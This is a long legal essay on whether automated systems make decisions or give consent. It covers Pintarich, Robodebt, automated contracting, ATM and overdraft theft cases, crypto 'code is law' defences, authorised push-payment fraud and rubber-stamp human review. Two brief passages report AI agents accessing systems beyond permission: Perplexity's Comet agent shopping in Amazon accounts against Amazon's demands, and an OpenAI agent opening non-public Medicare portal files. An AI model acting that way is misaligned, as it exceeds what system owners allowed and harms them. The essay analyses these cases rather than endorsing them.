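Celantano typed some details into a template for bulk letters. The system generated a letter in the name of a Deputy Commissioner and sent it on 8 December, and Celantano never read it. The letter offered to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and described this as a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. The sum was only about A$17,000 more than the tax alone. Pintarich's bank relied on the letter when it lent him money, and he paid the exact sum on 30 January.

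In February, Celantano told the accountant that the Office was still considering the interest. In May, the Office refused most of the request and demanded A$344,604.90. In August, it wrote that the December letter had been "issued in error". It cancelled part of the interest in 2016. Pintarich went to court, arguing that the December letter had already cancelled nearly all the interest and that the Office could not decide again. Celantano testified that he could not explain how the sentence about interest had got into the letter. He had made no decision about the interest, because he wrongly believed that he lacked the authority.

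### Whether a decision needs a mental process

All three appeal judges agreed that the letter, read naturally, meant the lump sum would settle the whole account. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington still ruled against Pintarich. They held that a decision to cancel the interest required "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward expression of that conclusion. Nobody had reached that conclusion, although the letter appeared to express it. They accepted that this might seem unfair and leave people unsure whether they could rely on official letters, but thought such situations were unlikely to arise often.

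Justice Kerr dissented. He thought a court should consider whether the officer's conduct was within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand his outward act as a decision. Celantano had the authority to cancel the interest, the request was his to deal with, and he meant to send a letter. Kerr compared him with an officer who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake in it and signs it without checking. He added that a court order is a decision even if it doesn't express what the judge intended. He also worried about third parties such as Pintarich's bank, which might not have lent the money without the letter.

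Kerr's argument is persuasive on who should bear the risk of a mistake, since Celantano could have read the letter and Pintarich had no way to know what Celantano was thinking. But Pintarich had some warning, because the Office sent him three statements before he paid showing that interest was still building up. The majority could also point to the statute. It allows an official to cancel this kind of interest only if satisfied of certain things, such as that special circumstances make it fair and reasonable, and no official had been satisfied of any of them.

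In October 2018, the High Court refused to hear a further appeal. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, called this a missed opportunity to reconsider what counts as a decision now that agencies rely so much on automation. She also reports that a senior tax official promised a Senate committee that the Office would take steps to make its computer-generated letters reliable.

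### A tax office without officers

Suppose the Office replaces Celantano with a program that reads each request, applies written criteria and posts a reply that no official sees. If the majority's test were applied literally, none of these replies would be a decision, even if the program worked perfectly, because nobody would have reached a conclusion about any taxpayer. A taxpayer whose interest the program cancelled could not rely on the cancellation, and a taxpayer whose request it refused would legally still be waiting for a decision.

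A defender of the majority could reply that officials reached their conclusions when they approved the criteria. This is plausible for a rule such as "cancel any interest below A$10", since whoever adopts it has in effect decided every case it covers. It is less plausible for the test of what is fair and reasonable in special circumstances, because the officials knew nothing about a taxpayer's circumstances when they approved the program. The majority also said their test was a general statement that may not apply to every issue, so they did not rule that a computer can never make a decision.

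Kerr had such systems in mind when he wrote that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" when technology has changed how agencies decide. But he also relied on an authorised officer's intention to send the letter, and the imagined office has no such officer. To extend his view, a court would have to treat the agency's choice to run the program as the authorisation.

A fault might then make the program cancel everyone's interest overnight. All the letters would look like decisions and come through the agency's usual channel. Under Kerr's view, the government would not necessarily be bound by all of them, because a decision can exist and still be invalid. He mentioned earlier cases in which an agency could treat its own seriously flawed decision as having no effect, but the Deputy Commissioner had chosen not to use that argument against Pintarich. On Kerr's approach, an agency that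 wants to withdraw a letter has to identify a legal flaw in the decision, and an officer's testimony that he was thinking of something else is not enough.

### Laws that make a program's decision an official's

A parliament can avoid much of this difficulty by enacting a "counts as" rule of its own. One example is section 66 of Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011, which the Federal Register of Legislation (2024) publishes. It lets the companies regulator, ASIC, arrange for programs under its control to make decisions under the Act. Each decision by a program "is taken to be a decision made by ASIC". In Jones and Sergot's notation, where s is Australian law:

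E(program, output) ⇒ₛ E(ASIC, decision)

Nobody at ASIC has to think about the application. The Act's rules suit this arrangement because they are mostly mechanical. The AAT, an Australian appeals tribunal, summarised a dispute in which ASIC had refused the name "Deco" because it was identical or nearly identical to the name of a company, "De.Co Pty Ltd". The tribunal upheld the refusal and remarked that rigid rules were consistent with an automatic system of registration.

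Section 495A of the Migration Act is much broader. According to LSJ's *Computer says no*, it dates from 2001 and covers any purpose for which the immigration minister may or must make a decision, exercise a power or comply with an obligation. The wording reproduced in Migration Alliance's *DIBP administrative decisions by computer* (2014) has no exception for decisions that need judgement. The immigration department relied on the section in 2012, when a senator asked what authority it had to let a program issue invitations under its SkillSelect visa scheme (Parliament of Australia's *Question Taken on Notice* (2012)). In The Koala News' *Home Affairs confirms computer-assisted processing used in student visa system*, the department says that automation assists decisions to grant visas but that a human officer always makes the decision to refuse one. This practice protects applicants, who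 rarely contest a grant, but the section as quoted does not require it.

These provisions are common. Huggins cites a news report from 2017 that found 29 of them, covering 11 federal agencies.

A provision of this kind, called a deeming rule, settles whose decision it is but doesn't make the decision correct, so some statutes add a way to fix mistakes. Another section of the business names law lets the Registrar replace a decision that a computer helped to make if the Registrar is satisfied that it is incorrect. The *National Health Act 1953* contains a similar power. The deemed author of a decision is also not necessarily liable for its consequences. The business names law protects the Registrar and the Registrar's staff from claims for damages over things they do in good faith under that part of the Act, including arranging for computers to assist.

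Section 66 would probably not have helped Pintarich, even if it had applied to tax. It covers decisions "made by the operation of a computer program", and the template only combined standard sentences with the figures Celantano typed. Neither the program nor Celantano had assessed the request for cancellation.

Advice to the people who plan new Australian laws is more cautious than section 495A. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), from the office that drafts federal bills, advises that a system needs express legislative authority before it can make administrative decisions. The law should also nominate someone, by position or title, as ultimately responsible. This is usually a minister or senior official, but can be an organisation such as ASIC. Agencies should take legal advice before automating decisions that involve discretion, such as whether someone is a "fit and proper person"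 to hold a licence. One danger is that a program will apply fixed criteria inflexibly where the law requires someone to consider the merits of each case.

Germany has put this caution into its general law on administrative procedure, in section 35a, which Ludwigs and Velling date to 1 January 2017. Under the text in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, an authority may issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. One such provision, Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, lets regional broadcasters issue broadcasting fee notices automatically, again only where they have no such latitude. The decision that Pintarich wanted would fail the German test because, under the Australian statute, the Commissioner "may" cancel interest, often depending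 on what is fair.

German tax and social security law have their own rules, which permit full automation as long as there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case (Guckelberger 2024, *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen*). The GDPR adds a right to human involvement in some automated decisions.

The absence of a mental process is less troubling under the German approach. When the law allows only one answer on given facts, an official's deliberation would add little, although the program can still get the facts or the law wrong.

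### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015 to recover overpaid welfare benefits, did both on a large scale. A program compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with the annual totals their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed, the agency asked the person to explain. If the person did not supply payslips or other details, the program divided the employer's total evenly across the period of employment the employer had reported, which was often the whole year.

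Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, which an annual total does not show. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in a year by working for 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each, and claims benefits only in the other 13, when she has no work. The program assigns her A$1,000 of income in each of the 26 fortnights. Assume a simplified benefit of A$500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$200.

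| | Actual income per fortnight | Averaged income per fortnight | Benefit due on actual income | Benefit due on averaged income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights with work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | A$0 | A$100 |
| 13 fortnights without work | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$500 | A$100 |

She received 13 × A$500 = A$6,500, the amount she was entitled to. On the averaged figures she was due only 13 × A$100 = A$1,300, so the program calculates a debt of A$5,200. Averaging would have given the right answer if she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight. Averaging can also understate a debt. Someone who wrongly claimed A$500 in each of the 13 working fortnights would owe A$6,500, but the program would calculate A$5,200.

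The program did these calculations correctly, and the averages added up to the correct annual total, so a check that compared the totals would have passed. The fault was in the rule that treated averaged income as enough to establish a debt. When Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the government conceded that averaged income alone was not evidence that could satisfy a decision-maker that she owed anything. An official who did the same calculations by hand would have had no more right to demand the money.

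Treating a program's decision as an official's could not have made the debts valid. HWL Ebsworth's *Automated decision making and administrative law* (2021) quotes a deeming rule from social security law, under which a program's decision "is taken to be a decision made by the Secretary", the head of the department. The program's decisions are therefore subject to the same legal limits as the Secretary's own, and the Secretary had no power to invent a debt without evidence.

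Huggins notes that by June 2017 a Senate committee had criticised the scheme for a "fundamental lack of procedural fairness" at every stage. But the government kept using averaged income until late 2019. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), a Vietnamese news article, reports that the scheme affected hundreds of thousands of people.

### Australia's unfinished reform

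In July 2023, a Royal Commission found that Robodebt had been unlawful. It also called on the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government*. Public consultation ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that in 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the task of developing the framework. Tin Tức reports that by November 2026 the department had not announced when it would publish a draft.

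Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. According to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), it would require agencies to disclose where they automate decisions, give people a right to a fast review, and let staff override the system in high-risk cases. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) identifies two Royal Commission recommendations that the bill would carry out. The House of Representatives was still considering the bill in November.

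Chaney's main recent example is a tool that assesses older people's need for home care. The tool often underestimated what people needed, and staff could not correct its results. She says the government later allowed corrections, but only where a result was "clearly incorrect". If staff can see that a result is wrong but cannot change it, a rule that names a senior official as the result's author does little for the person who needs care.

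Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Automated Decision Making* (2025) explains that from 10 December 2026 privacy policies must include key details about the use of automated decisions. The requirement will help people find out that a program was involved, but it will not determine whether the result is valid.

### Contracts that nobody reads

At Pintarich's appeal, the judges asked his lawyer whether he wanted to argue that the letter had formed a contract. Pintarich then applied to argue both this and estoppel, a doctrine that can stop someone from going back on a statement that another person has relied on. The court refused because he should have raised these arguments at trial, where the Deputy Commissioner could have answered them with evidence.

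In contract law, courts usually decide whether people have agreed by considering what their words and conduct would mean to a reasonable person. A shop that advertises a coat, takes the customer's money and hands over the coat has sold it, even if the shopkeeper was thinking about something else. Automated contracts still worried lawyers, because two programs might exchange messages without anyone at either company thinking about the deal.

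In the United States, section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 allows the "electronic agents" of two parties to form a contract even if no individual was aware of what the programs did or reviewed the terms. The Act is a model for state legislation that nearly every state has adopted, and it applies when the parties have agreed to do business electronically. A person can also form a contract with a program, for example by clicking a button that she is free not to click and that she has reason to know will complete a purchase. Other law determines the terms of the contract.

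Suppose a café's stock program orders 40 bags of coffee from a supplier's program at three in the morning. The café cannot escape the contract just because everyone was asleep. It could still argue that the messages never amounted to an acceptance, or that the contract is void for some other reason. The term "electronic agent" is slightly misleading, because the program is a tool. According to the official commentary, the necessary intention comes from the way people program and use it, so the café is bound by its choice to buy coffee this way.

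Section 10 of the Act gives some protection to an individual who makes a mistake when dealing with a program. If a customer types 100 instead of 10 and the program gives her no chance to correct the number, she can avoid the effect of her error. To do so, she must tell the seller promptly and follow reasonable instructions about returning the goods, and she must not have used them or benefited from them.

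The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It takes effect only in countries that enact it. Like the American Act, it prevents a court from denying a contract's validity solely because no person reviewed or intervened in what the system did. The parties can agree on a procedure for deciding whose action the system's action is. If they don't, it is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out.

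Under the Model Law, a party also cannot rely on an action by the other party's system if the other party could not reasonably have expected it and the first party knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected. Suppose the café's program orders 40,000 bags. The order counts as the café's, but a supplier who has sold it 40 bags a month for years could hardly claim to have thought the café wanted that many. If the supplier's program accepts the order without anyone noticing, a court has to decide whether the supplier knew, or should have known, that the order was unexpected.

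### Ten bitcoin for one ether

Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a similar problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency trading platform, and B2C2 traded on it with a program that its director, Maxime Boonen, had largely written. In April 2017, a mistake by Quoine cut its platform off from outside market prices, and most of the usual offers disappeared. B2C2's program had too few offers to calculate a price, so it used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, which Boonen had written into it. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

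At the same time, the platform's software wrongly calculated that some customers who traded with borrowed money no longer had enough security for their loans. It automatically bought ether on their behalf at B2C2's price. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for about 309 ether, which was worth about 12 bitcoin at the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although its terms described completed trades as irreversible. B2C2 sued.

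Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 knew or should have known about it. But nobody at B2C2 was watching when the trades happened. The majority reasoned that the programs were deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, and had no knowledge of their own. The majority therefore looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew from the time he wrote the program until the contracts were formed. He had chosen the fallback price to protect B2C2 when market data were scarce. He had not foreseen that buyers would accept it by mistake, or chosen it to exploit such a mistake. Quoine lost this point by four judges to one. The majority also thought that the buyers had been mistaken about how the platform would work, not about a term of the contract.

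Lord Mance, the dissenting judge, thought the law should adapt to trades made by computers. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Such a trader would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong, since nobody knowingly pays 250 times the market price.

The majority's approach has the advantage of relying on what a real person knew, which a court can hear evidence about. It fits B2C2, where one man had written the important parts of the program and could explain his reasons. It would be harder to apply to a program that fifty people had written over ten years, and it gives companies little reason to notice an obvious mistake after their software has profited from it. Lord Mance's approach avoids these difficulties but makes completed trades less certain, because a court could undo them based on what someone would have thought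 later.

Under the same approach, Australian judges could find the required mental process for a fully automated tax office in the people who designed the program and chose its criteria. Pintarich would still have lost, because whoever wrote the template's sentence about interest had presumably never heard of him. The Singapore judges left open what should happen when a program learns from data and its developers cannot predict what it will do. A court might then find that the developers knew very little about the price the program would offer.

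## Whether a system that lets an action through has given its owner's permission

The café's program can bind the café to a purchase because the café chose to buy coffee that way. People accused of theft, fraud or hacking sometimes make a similar argument about a bank's or a website's system:

1. The owner chose the system and the conditions under which it lets people act.
2. The system let this person do this.
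3. An owner permits whatever the system lets people do.
4. Therefore the owner permitted this act.

The first two claims are often true, so the dispute is usually about the third. The third claim is plausible for a museum with free entry whose turnstile opens for everyone, since anyone who walks through has the museum's permission. But if another museum charges £15 and a fault makes its turnstile open for everyone, a visitor who slips in without paying does not have permission. The two turnstiles behave identically, but the second museum still requires payment even though its turnstile has stopped enforcing it.

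### Cash from a closed account

A man in South Australia closed his bank account but kept the card, and later used it to withdraw A$200 from a cash machine. The machine was offline, so it could not look up his account. The bank had programmed it to pay up to that amount when offline to anyone with a card and the matching PIN.

A court convicted him of larceny, the common-law crime of dishonestly taking property without the owner's consent, and the High Court of Australia upheld the conviction in *Kennison v Daire* (1986). According to StudentVIP's *Criminal Law and Procedure Exam Notes*, the program's permission did not amount to the bank's consent, because the machine had no authority to consent for the bank. The bank took a risk of theft, presumably to keep serving its customers when the connection failed. A shop takes a similar risk by putting goods on open shelves, but taking that risk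 does not amount to consenting to theft.

Making a theft possible sometimes amounts to consent, as two older cases illustrate. In *R v Turvey* (1946), an employer learned that a man planned to steal from him and had an accomplice hand over the goods to trap him. This was not larceny, because the owner was willing for the man to have them. In *Martin v Puttick* (1968), a shopper hid some chops in her bag, and the shop's manager helped her pack her other purchases into it and gave it back. The court held that he had only made it easier for her to take the chops. Turvey's employer had decided that the man should have the goods, but nobody at the bank in *Kennison* had made such a decision about the A$200.

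A machine gives no consent even when it works exactly as programmed, but a bank teller has authority to pay customers, so her mistaken payment can still count as consent. In *R v Potisk* (1973), a teller used the wrong exchange rate for a customer's traveller's cheques. The customer noticed the overpayment only after leaving, and kept it. He was not guilty of larceny, because the teller had consented to hand over the money, even though she was mistaken about how much the bank owed.

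### An overdraft without a limit

The customer in *Moore v R* (2016) had a working account with St George Bank in New South Wales. Over two years, the bank's system let him withdraw about A$2 million more than he had. Stacklaw's *Which case won?* reports that he was convicted of dishonestly obtaining a financial advantage by deception and sentenced to four and a half years in prison. He served five months before a court released him on bail, and the Court of Criminal Appeal then acquitted him.

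The defendant had opened the account in his own name and had not lied to the bank, so the prosecution had to argue that he had deceived the bank's computer. In the English case *Davies v Flackett* (1973), the court had taken the view that nobody can deceive a machine because it has no mind. The law in New South Wales avoids this difficulty by extending "deception" to conduct that makes a computer respond in a way the person "is not authorised to cause".

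The appeal court read the terms of his account to decide whether he was authorised. They provided for withdrawals beyond the balance, with fees and interest calculated daily, and did not prohibit further withdrawals once the account was overdrawn. Gregoire and Nedim, in a commentary on the case, add that St George recorded each loan, charged for it and sent him statements of what he owed. The court considered him dishonest but held that the bank had authorised every withdrawal.

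*Moore* does not establish that when a system permits an action, its owner does too. The bank's terms were the customer's best evidence that it allowed his withdrawals. If they had prohibited withdrawals from an overdrawn account and a fault had let him make them anyway, the computer would have responded in the same way, but he would have lost that evidence. The bank had also permitted him only to borrow, so he still owed it the money. The man in *Kennison* had closed his account and had no agreement that could have turned his A$200 into a loan.

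On 12 June 2012, a computer fault at Ulster Bank let customers withdraw unlimited cash without reducing their balances, and one man made several withdrawals totalling €13,600. According to the Irish Examiner's *Case over ATM withdrawals dismissed*, an Irish judge dismissed the theft case against him because the State had not proved that the bank did not consent. The State had also not proved that the bank existed, so its evidence seems to have been weak overall.

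The dismissal does not show that Ulster Bank agreed to the withdrawals. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove that the owner did not consent. *Larceny*, a guide for judges from the Judicial Commission of New South Wales, includes this among the things a jury must find proved beyond reasonable doubt. A witness from the bank who explained what customers were allowed to withdraw might have been enough to prove it.

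### Access permission and authority

A hospital clerk's password may open every patient's record even though the hospital's rules let him read only the records of patients on his ward. His access permission is then wider than his authority. The reverse can also happen, as when a new doctor is entitled to read a record but her password does not work yet.

In *Van Buren v United States* (2021), the United States Supreme Court considered a database search that the system allowed but the user's employer prohibited. A police sergeant in Georgia had used his valid password to look up a licence plate in exchange for money, which broke his department's rules. Prosecutors charged him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which covers anyone who "exceeds authorized access" to a computer.

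The Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not. On the majority's reading, a person exceeds authorised access when he obtains information from a part of the computer that is off limits to him. If he is allowed into that part, he does not exceed his access, even if he enters it for a bad reason. The majority compared the question to whether a gate is up or down. They worried that the prosecution's reading would make it a crime for employees to send a personal email from a work computer against company policy.

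The ruling limits what this statute punishes, but it does not mean that the police department had permitted the sergeant's search, which broke department rules. The Court also left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and policies do too.

Orin Kerr, an American law professor, argued in 2016 that social norms determine what counts as authorised access to a computer, as they do for physical trespass. People understand that customers may enter a shop through its open door during business hours, but not through its chimney. For Kerr, someone who publishes a page on the open web invites anyone to visit it, while a password prompt signals that the area behind it is closed. A thief who types in a stolen password has no authorisation, even though the system accepts it.

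Kerr's approach explains why the same response from a computer can mean different things, but it helps less where people have not yet developed shared expectations. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a web browser whose AI agent can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon objected that Perplexity had ignored its demands to stop. Perplexity argued that the agent has the customer's permission because it acts for the customer. In March 2026, a federal judge granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, reasoning that Comet probably had permission from customers, but not from Amazon, to enter the customers' accounts. An appeals court then put the injunction on hold.

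A customer's permission and a website's permission cover different things. A hotel guest may invite a friend to her room, but the hotel can still ban the friend from the building. Similarly, a customer can let a software agent see her past Amazon orders, but Amazon still has some say over who uses its computers. The comparison favours Amazon, but a website with an unlimited veto could shut out software that helps blind customers or compares its prices with a competitor's. A court or legislature may therefore have good reasons to limit the veto, even if the website has never agreed to admit such programs.

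In 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal. The portal delivered the files, but that is weak evidence that the agency running it had agreed to the access. On Kerr's view, a court would have to ask whether the agent had used an address open to anyone or had got past something that marked the files as private. The agent's user could not give permission on the agency's behalf, whatever the user had asked the agent to do.

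### When the code is supposed to be the whole agreement

Defendants who trade on blockchains may have the best claim that a system's permission is all they needed. A blockchain is a record that many computers maintain together. Some blockchains run "smart contracts", programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency automatically. The slogan "code is law" comes from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who used it in 1999 to point out that software regulates people's behaviour much as law does. Some traders use it to mean that whatever a smart contract allows is permitted.

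The strongest form of their argument distinguishes *Kennison*, where the bank had an agreement with its customers and the machine's program was a rough way to carry it out. Some smart contracts have no such agreement behind them. Anyone may use them without asking, the code is public, and people who deposit money know that no manager will reverse a transaction. On this view, these users have accepted the code as the complete terms, which makes the argument's third claim true, and a court that added an unwritten rule after somebody had lost money would be changing those terms.

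People can agree to be bound by a program's result, so the argument that letting an action through amounts to permission has some basis. But it requires evidence that they agreed to every result the program allows. Someone who deposits savings in a lending program may accept that it will value borrowers' collateral automatically without accepting that borrowers may rig the prices it uses. Few depositors can read the code, though they arguably accepted that risk. And an agreement between users cannot override a law against market manipulation, which also protects people who never joined.

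*United States v Eisenberg* tested part of this argument. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg used two accounts to trade with himself on Mango Markets, an automated cryptocurrency platform. He then drove up the price of the platform's token, which made one account's contracts look far more valuable, and borrowed about $110 million against them. He said publicly that he had used the platform as its designers had built it. A New York jury convicted him of fraud and market manipulation in April 2024.

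In May 2025, the trial judge overturned the convictions. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because the prosecution had not proved that he made a false statement to the platform, which ran automatically and had no rule against what he did. The absence of deception also defeated the charge in *Moore*. The judge set aside the two commodities convictions because New York was the wrong place to try them, without deciding whether Eisenberg had manipulated the market.

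*United States v Peraire-Bueno* concerns two brothers who made about $25 million in roughly 12 seconds in April 2023. They targeted trading programs that look for other people's pending transactions on the Ethereum blockchain and profit by placing their own transactions around them. According to the prosecution, the brothers attracted these programs with bait transactions and then sent a false digital signature to a relay, a service that keeps proposed transactions hidden until they are final. The relay revealed the transactions early, and the brothers rearranged them at the expense of the programs' owners. The defence described this as a winning strategy against predatory programs. The jury could not agree, so the judge declared a mistrial in November 2025, and prosecutors asked for a second trial.

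If the prosecution's account is right, "code is law" is a weaker defence for the brothers than for Eisenberg. Eisenberg's trades were real, although he made them to distort a price. The brothers would have obtained the hidden transactions with a signature that misrepresented what they were doing. If the relay's code was the only test a signature had to pass, the traders must have agreed to let anyone who could fool the relay see their transactions, which is hard to believe of people who paid for secrecy.

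### A real instruction based on a lie

Bank customers also make the opposite complaint, that a payment passed every check but was not really theirs. *Authorisation vs Consent* (Eden, 2021) discusses a man whom thieves drugged and forced to send them money through his banking apps. He used his own passwords, PINs and biometrics. Revolut, one of his banks, called the payments authorised even though he had not consented to them. His banks refused to refund him until the press took up his case.

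Revolut's phrase fits a legal definition based on procedure, though it sounds contradictory. Under the United Kingdom's payment regulations, a payment is authorised only if the payer consents to it in the form and by the procedure agreed with the bank. This is close to what Faden and Beauchamp call effective consent.

In *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023), the United Kingdom's Supreme Court considered the case of Fiona Philipp, a Barclays customer. Criminals had persuaded her and her husband that their savings were in danger and needed to be moved to "safe accounts". In March 2018, she visited Barclays branches twice and asked the bank to send £400,000 and then £300,000 to the United Arab Emirates. The bank telephoned her each time to confirm. A police officer had warned the couple about the fraud before the first transfer, but the criminals had told them not to cooperate with the police.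 The couple lost most of their life savings.

Mrs Philipp argued that the bank should have refused to pay if it had reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, because the payments did not reflect what she really intended. Lord Leggatt rejected this argument, and the other four judges agreed with him. He reasoned that a person who acts on a false belief still intends to act, even if the belief came from someone else's lie. Her instructions were therefore valid, and a bank must ordinarily carry out a valid instruction without judging whether it is wise.

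In English law, a person who agrees to a transaction because of fraud can usually set it aside against the fraudster, but not against an innocent party such as the bank. Mrs Philipp's instruction therefore gave Barclays permission to pay without giving the criminals a right to keep the money. HGM Legal's *UK Supreme Court puts Quincecare ‘duty’ back in its box* notes that the court allowed a trial of her separate claim that the bank had not done enough to recover the money afterwards.

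Leggatt mentioned a possible limit to literal obedience. An Australian judge had given the example of a carrier who is told to leave goods on a particular loading platform and arrives to find the factory on fire. The carrier should not leave the goods there, because the owner would not want that if the owner knew what the carrier knew. The same judge thought a bank should sometimes ignore an instruction for this reason. Leggatt did not decide whether that was the correct test.

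He also thought that a bank may have to make inquiries if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a customer lacks the mental capacity to manage her account. This could matter for a drugged customer, but only if the bank has some sign of his condition. A cashier might notice that he is slurring his words, but a phone app that checks only his fingerprint would not detect his condition and so would not stop the transaction.

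Leggatt treated who should bear the loss as a separate question and left it to regulators and Parliament. Since 7 October 2024, British rules have required payment firms to reimburse many victims of such frauds, even though the victims authorised the payments. The sending and receiving firms share the cost equally. The rules cover transfers within Britain's Faster Payments system, so they probably would not have helped Mrs Philipp.

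### An instruction from someone without authority

The bank's position changes when someone else gives the instruction on the customer's behalf. In the 1920s, Sir Harold Reckitt went abroad and gave his solicitor, Lord Terrington, power to manage his affairs. He told his bank that this included signing cheques "without restriction". Terrington used one of Sir Harold's cheques towards a Rolls-Royce for himself. The House of Lords held that Terrington had no authority to do this, because nobody could reasonably think Sir Harold had agreed to let his solicitor steal from him.

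Terrington's power to sign, like the clerk's hospital password, let him do more than he was entitled to do. Leggatt's general rule is that an agent has authority to act only honestly and for the person he represents. A bank may still rely on a dishonest agent's apparent authority, which is the authority the customer has made him seem to have. But if the circumstances would make a reasonable banker suspect that the agent is defrauding the customer, the bank must check before it pays. If it pays without checking and the agent had no authority, it cannot take the money from the customer's account, even if checking would not have exposed the fraud.

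In *Moorwand Ltd v Gareth Anthony Hamblin & Ors*, Foxton (2026) applied this rule to a company that had never had an honest agent. In February 2017, a fraudster set up RND Global in the name of John Stanfield, a real man who knew nothing about it. The fraudster then opened accounts for it with Moorwand, an electronic payment firm, using a copy of a page from Stanfield's passport. The date of birth on the application did not match the passport. One invoice was older than the company and named a different customer. A Moorwand employee wrote that a document offered as proof of the company's address "looks fake", but there was no evidence that anyone asked for another.

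Gareth and Marilyn Hamblin paid £160,000 into RND's account that July, believing they were investing in automated currency trading. Most of the money was gone within ten days, much of it spent on Bitcoin. They later sued Moorwand on behalf of RND, the company the fraudster had used to deceive them. They argued Moorwand should have suspected that the person emptying the account was stealing from RND.

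The trial judge found that nothing had put Moorwand on inquiry, but a High Court judge reversed the decision in 2025 and ordered Moorwand to restore the £160,000. In his view, the payments were authorised under the payment regulations because Moorwand had "punctiliously observed" the agreed procedure, but it still had a duty to check whether the instructions came from someone entitled to give them. On this reasoning, a payment can be authorised under the regulations and still lack the authority of the company whose money it is.

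In July 2026, Lord Justice Foxton concluded that Moorwand's appeal should succeed. He found no legal error that would justify replacing the trial judge's assessment of the evidence. But he called that assessment favourable to Moorwand and said he would have seen no basis for interfering if the High Court judge had originally decided the point. The judgment therefore does not establish that a payment firm is safe whenever it follows its procedure. He heard no argument about how authorisation under the regulations affects the duty to check.

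The High Court judge had also described the real Stanfield as the person authorised to act for RND. Foxton thought this would be wrong, because nobody can become a director or member of a company without agreeing to it. The public register named Stanfield as RND's director, but that entry was no substitute for his agreement. Foxton did not decide whether the fraudster, using Stanfield's name, was the real director.

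Moorwand's lawyers told the appeal court that a computer had made the payments automatically. Foxton declined to consider whether this would change the duty to check, since there was no evidence about how the payments were made and nobody had raised the point at trial. In the earlier cases, bank employees had handled the instructions and could have become suspicious. If no employee sees a payment, a court will have to decide whether the firm must program its system to look for signs of fraud or has no duty to check because nobody was there to notice them.

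## When human approval is more than another check

Organisations often put a person into an automated pipeline hoping that person will notice a problem and stop the action. The supervisor in the hospital example was there for that reason, and he clicked "approve" after four seconds.

Suppose he approves every file that passes the software check and rejects every file that fails. In the earlier notation, where C(x, S) is the check's result for file x and specification S, his decision A(x) is then

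A(x) = C(x, S)

for every file. Anyone who knows the program's result can predict his, so his approval is no evidence of anything the program hadn't already established. To add something, he must be able to respond to facts that the program did not consider or could not judge. He needs authority over the matter, relevant information, time, competence and a real ability to refuse.

### Removing one condition at a time

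Suppose a technician borrows the supervisor's login, reads the patient's old consent form carefully and approves a transfer that the patient did agree to. His finding is good evidence that the transfer is right, but he had no right to decide for the hospital. A supervisor who has that authority but lacks the other conditions can make the decision, but it is poor evidence that the transfer is right.

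The supervisor in the original example cannot catch a copied consent flag if he sees only a summary. If he can open the form but has 600 transfers to approve in an hour, he has six seconds for each form, which takes a minute to read. Even with a whole afternoon for one file, the supervisor, who trained as an accountant, might not realise that a rare genetic variant could identify the patient.

A person reviewing transfers may see a problem and be unable to act on it. If "approve" is the only button on the screen, he has nothing to decide. If his managers reprimand anyone who delays a transfer, he can still refuse, but he may approve to avoid a reprimand, so his approvals are weaker evidence that he found nothing wrong.

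How fully an approver must meet each condition depends on the case. A radiologist, for example, may recognise a badly broken arm in two seconds. An approver who meets every condition has the opportunity to judge, but can still click "approve" without looking.

### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported on a system at the American health insurer Cigna that compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of the tests and procedures Cigna would pay for with that diagnosis. The system sent mismatches to company doctors, who signed the denials. According to ProPublica, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor described signing denials in batches without opening patients' files. Cigna disputed the report and said the process sped up payment for routine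 screenings.

A doctor might be able to confirm in a second that a diagnosis is not on a list, but the program had already checked that. The doctor could have added a judgment about whether this patient needed the test anyway, which would normally require reading her file.

American mortgage companies had a similar problem with sworn statements. To foreclose on a home, a lender often had to give the court a statement from someone with personal knowledge of the loan. Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of GMAC Mortgage, testified in 2009 and 2010 that he signed about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month without personal knowledge of the facts in them. Even if he spent the whole working day signing, he had only about a minute for each. In 2012, five large mortgage companies agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states over such "robo-signing" and other abuses.

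Many of the borrowers were behind on their payments, so many of the statements probably stated the debt correctly. But the courts had asked for sworn statements from someone who knew the facts. Stephan swore that he knew them when he did not, whereas the tax officer in *Pintarich* only failed to read his letter.

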